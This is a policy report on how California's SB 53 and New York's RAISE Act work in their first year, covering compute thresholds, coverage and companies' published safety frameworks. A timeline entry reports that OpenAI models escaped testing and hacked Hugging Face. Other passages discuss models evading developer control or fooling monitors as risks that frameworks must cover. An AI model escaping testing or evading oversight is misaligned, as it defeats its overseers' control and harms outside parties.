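# The First Year of California's and New York's Frontier AI Laws: Compliance, Oversight and Legal Challenges

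## What the California and New York laws require

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the companies that build these models to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe and to report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, shares most of SB 53's wording and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

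Neither law sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that AI companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so under SB 53 the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. The law also gives public bodies the means to check what the companies claim. Compliance therefore depends mostly on whether a company published or sent the required documents and then did what it promised in them.

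### Definitions

Which duties apply to whom depends on a few definitions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The bill defines a foundation model as a general-purpose AI model that is trained on broad data and can adapt to many different tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Which models exceed that threshold is disputed.

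A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. The computing power a company intends to use also counts, so the law can apply before the model is finished. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Revenue in 2025 therefore determines whether a developer counts as large in 2026, and a small laboratory inside a large corporate group counts as large.

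Catastrophic risk has a narrower meaning in the statute than in ordinary speech. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
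- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving other software where the model made no material contribution. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. Because the harm must arise from a single incident, $2 billion in losses spread over thousands of unconnected frauds would probably not qualify, even if the model played a large part in them.

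### The duties in SB 53

The frontier AI framework is the document on which most of the other duties depend. Only large frontier developers owe one. Such a company must write the framework, publish it clearly and conspicuously on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. This duty has applied since 1 January 2026. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework
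2. setting and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
3. applying mitigations on the basis of those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report
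7. securing unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) against unauthorized modification or transfer
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. governing itself internally so that staff carry out these processes
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The company chooses what to put under each heading. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. A company can therefore comply in full with modest commitments, but if it promises more than the law requires, it must keep the promise, because failing to follow its own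 framework is a violation. Each large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must publish a transparency report on their websites before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A large frontier developer must also summarize the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow the framework for that model. A developer may put all this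 in a system card, the longer report on capabilities and safety tests that developers usually issue at release.

Deployment here means making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. A company therefore needs no transparency report for a model that only its own staff use, even if it is the company's most capable model.

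Developers may redact both kinds of published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what sort of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

A large frontier developer must send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own frontier models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer notifies Cal OES in writing of another reasonable schedule. They are exempt from disclosure under the California Public Records Act, and within Cal OES only staff with a specific need to know may read them.

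Incident reports also go to Cal OES, and every frontier developer must file them. A critical safety incident is one of four kinds of event, three of which require actual harm. The developer must report it within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as a police or public safety agency. Members of the public can also report incidents to Cal OES, which must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. These reports are also exempt from public records requests, although Cal OES and the Attorney General may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

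Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to SB 53's. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and failing to meet that standard would violate SB 53. The New York and Illinois laws contain similar provisions, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

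Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they implement or comply with their frameworks. The ban applies at any time and to any audience. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances is not a violation, so a claim does not break the law merely because it later proves wrong.

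The whistleblower rules cover employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers may not stop these employees from reporting, or punish them for reporting, a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. The protection applies to reports made to the Attorney General, federal authorities, or people inside the company who have authority over the employee or the power to investigate. Developers must notify covered employees of these rights, either by keeping a notice posted at all times or in writing at least once a year. Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the person who made the report every month on the investigation, and share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter.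 These reports and responses stay inside the company, and covered employees' reports to the Attorney General are exempt from public records requests.

### Penalties in California

Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, through a civil lawsuit. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation equals 0.2% of annual revenue. The act does not define a single violation, so it is unclear whether, for instance, ignoring one part of a framework for months would count once or many times.

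A large frontier developer is subject to the act's civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or does not follow its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, report incidents and avoid prohibited false or misleading statements, but the act sets no civil penalty for them if they fail to do so. The whistleblower rules are separate, in California's Labor Code. Employees can sue to enforce them, and a court may award attorney's fees to an employee who wins.

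### The RAISE Act's matching duties

New York amended the RAISE Act heavily after the governor signed it, so accounts of the bill the legislature first passed no longer describe the law accurately. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the original provisions and replaced them with new ones that use the same definitions of frontier model, large frontier developer and catastrophic risk as SB 53. The amended act applies to frontier models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. An office within the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS) takes the role that Cal OES has in California.

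| Duty | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier AI framework | Describes how the company "approaches" ten matters | Describes "in detail" how the company "handles" the same ten |
| Transparency report | At or before deployment | Same |
| Incident report | To Cal OES within 15 days of discovery | To the DFS office within 72 hours |
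| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | To an appropriate authority within 24 hours | Same |
| Internal-use risk summary | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Every three months, or on another schedule that the DFS office agrees to |
| False or misleading statements | Banned | Same |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act |
| Disclosure statement | None | Large frontier developers file with the DFS office, renew every two years and share the office's costs |
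| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot delay the report by putting off its own conclusion. A company that chooses an equivalent federal standard must still send New York's DFS office copies of its federal reports at the same time as it files them, which California does not require.

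As in California, the larger penalties apply only to large frontier developers, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. The codified penalty section, the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), does not create a right for private parties to sue. After notice and a hearing, the DFS office may itself impose a smaller fine of $1,000 for each day that a company's disclosure statement is missing or contains false information that has not been corrected.

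### Timeline, September 2025 to January 2027

- 29 September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53.
- 19 December 2025: New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in its original form, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 took effect.
- 27 March 2026: Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act, a date that AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* attributes to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright.
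- August 2026: OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed. Its own models had escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.
- 18 September 2026: Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*.
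- 30 September 2026: Newsom's deadline for signing the year's bills passed. Two new laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, set up a state-recognized system for auditing AI, including independent verification organizations, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).
- 18 November 2026: Newsom proposed emergency shutdown authority over AI, baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight and a cap on recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI), as Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*.
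- 1 January 2027: the RAISE Act takes effect. By the same date, California's Department of Technology must send the Legislature its first recommendations on whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer.
- From 1 January 2027: Cal OES must report each year to the Legislature and the Governor on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from covered employees. Both reports contain only anonymized, aggregated information. The DFS office's first annual report falls due a year later, from 1 January 2028.

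## Which companies and models the laws reach

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties are limited to companies that also have more than $500 million in revenue, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out soon after SB 53 passed. Outsiders can usually find out a large company's revenue, but they can only estimate how much computing went into its models.

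### How the computing count works

The count covers integer and floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. Developers rarely publish the total, so outsiders use a rule of thumb to estimate it for the original training run. They multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (words or parts of words), then multiply the result by 6. For each token, training takes roughly six operations per parameter, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

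Suppose that an invented company trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^13) = 7.5 × 10^25 operations

The result is three quarters of the threshold, so the model is not yet a frontier model. The company then spends another 3 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts. Under SB 53, these operations count toward the model's total, which is now 1.05 × 10^26. The company must therefore publish a transparency report before or when it deploys the model.

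A different design could keep the same company well below the threshold. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those active parameters. If the invented model used 100 billion of its 500 billion parameters for each token, the original run would take 1.5 × 10^25 operations. The same 3 × 10^25 operations of later training would bring the total to 4.5 × 10^25, less than half the threshold.

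Later training counts toward a model's total, so a series of updates can turn an ordinary model into a frontier model. If the company kept improving its first model (the one at 7.5 × 10^25) in rounds of 10^25 operations each, the third round would take it over the threshold. The count starts at zero for a model trained from scratch, apparently even if the company trains it on the outputs of a larger model, a common way to make small models more capable. The definition in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, does not mention that technique or the computing spent on experiments, abandoned runs or generating training data. A company near the threshold therefore has some room to leave that computing out of its total.

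The act is clearer about companies that build on someone else's model. A company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, so a startup that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model does not qualify. But if one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and a second company adds 3 × 10^25, the result appears to be a frontier model, even though neither company has used enough computing power to be a frontier developer.

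### How the revenue test works

The $500 million test counts all gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates, not only revenue from AI or from California. An affiliate is any person or entity that controls the developer, is under its control, or is under the same control, directly or through intermediaries. Google DeepMind's revenue, for example, is combined with that of its parent company, Alphabet.

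The act does not define "control". A parent company that owns all of a laboratory clearly controls it, but an investor with a large minority stake might not.

Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, the heavier duties apply to fast-growing companies only after a delay. A frontier developer with $450 million in revenue in 2025 and $4 billion in 2026 would not count as large until 1 January 2027. Throughout 2026 it would not need a frontier AI framework or face civil penalties under the act, even if its models were among the most capable in the world.

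### Which duties apply to a company's smaller models

Even one frontier model makes a company a frontier developer, and the definition sets no end date for that status. Most of the duties, however, concern particular models. The company's framework must apply to its frontier models. The company owes a transparency report only when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and its internal-use risk summaries cover only its own use of frontier models. It must report critical safety incidents involving its frontier models, but the act only encourages reports of incidents involving other foundation models.

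The ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk is also limited to frontier models, because the act defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model. The whistleblower rules bind the company as an employer.

If a company writes a framework that also covers its smaller models, it arguably has to follow the framework for those models too. Otherwise, a company with one frontier model and ten models just below the threshold owes a transparency report only for the frontier model, even if some of the others are more capable.

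### Evidence that leading models fall below the threshold

In December 2026 it became clear that this was a practical problem. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high.

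SB 53 counts compute used for reinforcement learning. Kaplan's figure includes it, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that links to a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. The post also quotes Anthropic as saying that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Claude Opus 5.5, were above the threshold, and that several earlier Opus models were below it.

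Kaplan's statement does not exempt Anthropic from SB 53, because it concerned only most of the year's models, and a single model above the threshold would make the company a frontier developer. But SB 53 did not require a transparency report for any Claude model below the threshold, so anything Anthropic published about catastrophic risk from those models went beyond what the act required for them.

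Critics had predicted this problem when the act was new. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argued that a fixed threshold would come to miss powerful models trained with less computing, while still catching older, inefficient ones. It cited a historical pattern of algorithmic efficiency often doubling every 16 months. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train at the start of 2026 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 four years later. Efficiency may improve faster than that, since Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities.

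*California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, raised the opposite concern, that more developers would cross the threshold over time. Both can happen at once, because more companies can afford a training run of 10^26 operations as computing gets cheaper, while the leading companies learn to build better models with less computing.

A threshold also gives companies a reason to stay under it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reported that some observers worried developers might train their models with just under 10^26 operations. Nothing in Kaplan's article suggests that Anthropic did so, and companies have good commercial reasons to train efficiently whatever the law requires.

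### Who is covered

California has no official list of frontier developers, and SB 53 does not require a company to declare that it is one. Brookings estimated that the law covers about five to eight companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on 10 August 2026, named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as developers of the leading systems but did not say which companies were covered. These six companies are the most likely candidates, but being large or well known does not by itself bring a company under the law.

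The Brookings estimate is seriously flawed because the same article says that no current foundation model meets the threshold, which it places several orders of magnitude above current training runs. If that were true, the law would cover only companies that had already started training a larger model. Brookings seems to have treated the revenue test as a separate basis for coverage, but a company's revenue matters only if it is already a frontier developer. The claim about training runs also fits poorly with Kaplan's statement, because if most of Anthropic's models in 2026 were below the threshold, some were probably above it.

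At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. She also said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met the act's thresholds when it passed.

Mission Local took this to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident. It could at least as plausibly refer to the computing power threshold, since companies can be above or below that on the day a law passes. If so, Bauer-Kahan was questioning whether the act applied to anyone yet, which is a more basic doubt than whether companies were following it.

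Companies' statements and publications only partly show which companies and models the laws cover. Brookings noted that Anthropic publicly endorsed the final version of SB 53, but a company can support a law without saying which of its models the law covers. Publishing a framework doesn't prove that a company is covered either, because the major developers were already publishing them voluntarily, according to the Legislature's findings in the act.

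The uncertainty could matter in court, because to win a penalty over a missing transparency report, the Attorney General would presumably have to show that the model took more than 10^26 operations to train, and the developer has the records that could prove it. New York will require disclosure statements, which should give a state its first list of companies that accept they are covered, though the list will not include smaller frontier developers.

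### Chinese and other foreign developers

SB 53's definition of a frontier developer has no geographic limit, so it includes a company in Beijing or Paris that trains a model above the threshold. The revenue test also counts the revenue of the company's affiliates anywhere in the world. Putting a frontier model's weights online for anyone to download counts as deployment, so it would require a transparency report.

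The RAISE Act requires a link to New York, but a foreign company that offers its model to New Yorkers would probably have one.

Neither Brookings nor the Assembly's background paper named a Chinese developer. As with American companies, outsiders cannot confirm how much computing a model took, and an efficiently trained model may fall below the threshold. Enforcement is also an obstacle, because California's only remedy against a developer that fails to publish is a civil lawsuit, which is hard to pursue against a company with no staff or assets in the United States. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that countless open-source models are already free to download, many of them from overseas, and that nobody fully understands how they behave or what risks they pose.

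### The yearly review of the definitions

The Legislature expected the definitions to become outdated. The act's findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition, according to a September analysis by the California State Assembly (2025). Amendments removed that power and instead required the state's Department of Technology to report to the Legislature. The department can recommend a new threshold, but only the Legislature can adopt one.

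The review covers three definitions, and the act sets a goal for each. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to those that are well-resourced. The California Department of Technology lists what it must take into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, aligning with any federal definition as far as the act's purposes allow
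- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government
- whether a company can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover it
- how simple the test is to apply
- whether people outside the company can verify the result.

These aims conflict. A computing threshold is simple, and a company can plan around it before training starts, but outsiders cannot verify whether a model meets it, and it is no longer a good measure of capability. A test of what a model can do would identify frontier models better, and outsiders with access to the model could run it. But a company could not be sure of the result until it had trained the model.

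Kaplan's article discusses another possible measure, pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It can forecast a model's strength at that stage, but it does not capture the effects of the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan considered it as a way for companies to pace AI development, not as a legal definition.

Lowering the threshold would be simpler. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 operations, as did a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026. Either would cover the efficient version of the hypothetical model above, at 4.5 × 10^25 operations. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that the draft bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage startups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). SB 53's revenue test would partly address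 that objection, because small companies above a lower threshold would have only the lighter duties.

The department accepted public input until 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027, and the state's online list of agency reports showed none filed as of August. Meanwhile, the Governor's office called for mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Such standards would make the 10^26 threshold less important. Changes in California would not alter New York's definitions, so the two laws could soon cover different companies.

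## The safety frameworks developers published

A large frontier developer's framework must cover ten matters, from its thresholds for dangerous capabilities to the risk from its own use of its models. The statute, which Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* reproduces, requires the company to describe only how it "approaches" each one, but the company must comply with whatever it writes, so its obligations depend on its wording. The state can enforce a promise such as "we will delay the release", but a developer that writes "we may consider a delay" can release the model on schedule without violating its framework.

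Many developers already had safety policies to publish. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve companies with such policies, including all seven discussed here. Most of the policies focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behavior, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

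### The documents and their dates

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) set out to collect every public version of the twelve companies' frameworks and any explanations the companies published for their revisions. The collection runs to September 2026, and most of the dates below come from it.

| Company | In place on 1 January 2026 | Latest version as of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, 19 December 2025 | Version 2, 24 July 2026 |
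| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework version 2, 15 April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, 22 September 2025 | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1, 3 February 2025 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework (version 2), 7 April 2026 |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, 30 December 2025 | Revised version, 30 June 2026 |
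| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, 8 February 2025 | Revised version, February 2026 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, 9 February 2025 | No later version |

On the day SB 53 took effect, only Anthropic and xAI had frameworks dated after the Governor signed it. The other five companies had older policies, the most recent being Google DeepMind's, published a week before the signing. SB 53 does not require a company to write a new document or to state which document it regards as its framework, so an older policy could satisfy the law if it covered all ten matters.

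Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major company to publish a compliance plan. In its announcement, Anthropic said that the framework covers cyber offense, AI sabotage, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The framework sorts model capabilities into tiers for each kind of risk and also covers mitigations, model weight protection and incident response.

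xAI (2025) published its framework eleven days later and stated in it that the document complies with SB 53. It deals with two broad risks, malicious use and loss of control.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it names as its frontier AI framework under SB 53, on 28 May 2026, almost five months after the duty began. The only OpenAI policy of this kind that Zhu found in place before then was the Preparedness Framework, written months before SB 53 passed, so it presumably served as the company's framework from January to May. Which document bound OpenAI in early 2026 matters for the allegations, covered later, that it broke its own framework.

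Several developers also use these documents to comply with European law. By December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which also requires a safety framework. OpenAI's new framework and xAI's revised one use the code's four risk categories: cyber offense, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

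### Why Anthropic and OpenAI keep two documents

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a framework for legal compliance and a separate voluntary policy. Zhu found no separate compliance document for the other companies. Anthropic said it would use its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy would set out what it considers best practice, even where that exceeds or differs from the law. OpenAI (2026) described its voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, in similar terms when it announced its new compliance framework.

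Keeping a voluntary policy separate from the frontier AI framework has a legal advantage. Suppose a company promises to stop training a model until its security reaches a certain standard. If the promise is in the framework, continuing to train is a violation that can cost up to $1 million. Deleting the promise would probably be a material modification, which the company must justify publicly within 30 days. If the promise is only in a voluntary policy, the company can drop it at any time.

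Anthropic had made a similar promise in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training if a model's capabilities called for a stricter security standard than the company had in place. On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 removed that commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay would last only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as voluntary.

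Anthropic announced the change and explained it at length. An employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. The research organization GovAI concluded in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints was better than keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

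Two months earlier, Anthropic had praised SB 53 for preventing companies from quietly abandoning their safety commitments. The law can do this only for commitments in a document that counts as a frontier AI framework, and Anthropic had just said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would not be one.

The voluntary policies may still have some legal force. A company could violate SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements by claiming to follow its voluntary policy when it knew it was not. It would not violate the ban by making a promise in good faith and later withdrawing it.

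The Attorney General could also argue that a voluntary policy is itself a frontier AI framework. The act defines a framework as documented technical and organizational protocols for dealing with catastrophic risk, and the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework arguably fit that definition, whatever the companies call them. The argument is somewhat stronger against OpenAI, which wrote that its two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices" and whose legal document refers readers to an appendix of the voluntary one for details of how the company governs deployment. But both companies have named the document they regard as binding, and a court might be reluctant to penalize a company for promising more in a separate policy than the law requires.

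The two kinds of document also cover different models. OpenAI noted that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal computing thresholds. The Frontier Governance Framework applies to models that meet either SB 53's threshold or the EU's lower one, so it covers some models that SB 53 does not. If the duty to follow a framework extends to every model the framework covers, OpenAI's promises about those additional models may also be enforceable in California.

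In some respects, the legal document is stricter than the voluntary one. The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection, and the Frontier Governance Framework has no such clause. At Anthropic, Zhu traced a commitment that gained legal force but lost most of its detail when it moved from the voluntary document to the compliance framework. The old Responsible Scaling Policy promised plans for independent validation of the company's threat models, sample-based audits of its security controls, and tests by renowned outside experts. After version 3.0 dropped these, the closest equivalent was a sentence in the compliance framework saying that Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed.

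### The threshold for serious cyber capability

Of the published thresholds for dangerous hacking ability, OpenAI's are among the more detailed. OpenAI uses three tiers:

- In Tier 1, the model gives help equivalent to public resources, or material technical assistance with known methods of attack.
- In Tier 2, it gives small organizations a substantial boost, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.
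- In Tier 3, a model with tools can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets from nothing more than a high-level goal.

The tiers describe capabilities, but OpenAI does not attach particular safeguards to any of them. Its firmest commitment is a general one not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until further mitigations have reduced the risk enough. OpenAI decides what is acceptable through a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. It also sets levels of test performance in advance that suggest a model may have reached a new tier, but it does not publish those levels in the framework. An outsider could therefore show that OpenAI broke the deployment commitment only with evidence that the company itself had judged the risk unacceptable and deployed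 the model anyway.

xAI's first framework had no cyber threshold at all. xAI wrote that outside assessments had found its models less capable at hacking than a human professional, so it relied on training and instructing them to refuse clearly criminal requests. Six months later, xAI (2026) wrote that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help with reconnaissance, developing exploits and planning operations. It described benchmarks, refusal training, filters and monitoring, but still set no level of capability at which it would do something more.

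In the revised document, xAI writes that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" before accepting any remaining risk, but it defines no tiers for cyber risk. The sentence appears word for word in the framework OpenAI published a month earlier, where it refers to defined tiers. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it defines the thresholds it uses, and it is doubtful that a reference to undefined tiers meets that requirement.

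Anthropic's framework has tiers for cyber offense, which the company revised on 2 March 2026 along with the tiers for other risks. Anthropic wrote in its changelog that it made the revisions to align the tiers more closely with its "evolving threat models and capability assessments". It is unclear from this explanation whether the cyber threshold went up or down.

Meta's rule has a clearer consequence and applies to its "high" risk threshold in general. If tests before mitigation show that a model has crossed the threshold, Meta will not deploy it externally without strong additional evidence that its mitigations hold up against attack and reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The rule commits Meta to act, and an investigator could ask to see the evidence. It is weaker than Meta's previous rule, under which those test results alone would have ruled out external release.

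Google DeepMind gave itself more discretion before SB 53 took effect. Zhu documents that version 3.0 of its framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding on deployment. Version 3.0 also changed a statement that the company "will" update a model's safety case (its argument that the model is safe enough) through adversarial testing to one that it "may" do so if it considers this necessary.

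For comparison, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for companies subject to SB 53 and the EU code, sets a measurable cyber threshold. Under the draft, a model reaches the threshold when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must have security strong enough to stop most attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the company must verify the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking capabilities.

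Companies can reasonably argue against putting numbers like these into a binding document. Tests go out of date quickly, and a model that fails one may still be dangerous with better tools or prompting, as OpenAI acknowledges by treating one-time test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. METR warned that its example safeguards might not be sufficient. But a company can promise to act when a model reaches a specified number and keep the option to act sooner. California has yet to settle how detailed frameworks should be, and Singer and colleagues expect that choice to shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

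### Risk from internal use

SB 53 requires a framework to cover risk from internal use, but as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, the act does not specify what a company should disclose about that use. They suggest disclosing, among other things, how long internal models run without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, which uses the company prohibits, and whether it has tested a model's ability to fool its monitors.

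OpenAI's framework covers internal use narrowly. Its risk assessments cover models released to outsiders, but they cover internal models only "in some cases", which the framework does not specify, and only for the risk that a model circumvents oversight. SB 53 lists that risk as one example of the risks from internal use. OpenAI's wording appears to exclude others, such as an employee using an unreleased model to plan a cyberattack. OpenAI could respond that SB 53 requires only a description of its approach, and that its description is accurate. That response is easier to defend as compliance with the duty to publish than as fulfillment of the provision's purpose, which is to show how a company manages internal risk in general.

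The wording in xAI's revised framework is much broader. xAI states that it will proceed with developing, marketing or using a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Read literally, this covers internal use and even training, and "will only proceed" is firm wording. However, the framework does not say what level of risk is acceptable, so the promise is hard to break. In its first framework, xAI treated internal use mainly as something it might disclose, listing the share of its code written by its models among the things it "may" publish.

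Google DeepMind has a threshold for models that speed up AI research, which mostly concerns how a developer uses its own models. Until September 2025, a model reached the first level if it had made AI progress substantially faster, or could do so, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. Version 3.0 dropped the example and the reference to a model's potential, leaving a model that "has been used" to speed up progress substantially from historical rates. The change of tense matters at least as much as the loss of the number, which Zhu highlights. Under the new wording, the company crosses the threshold only after the acceleration has happened, which is late for a rule meant to prompt precautions.

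Anthropic's legally binding framework has a comparable threshold for automated research and development, in its section on sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic revised that threshold on 8 June 2026, and revised it again on 24 July to match a change it had made 16 days earlier to its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The voluntary policy also provides for regular risk reports that cover some models Anthropic uses only internally.

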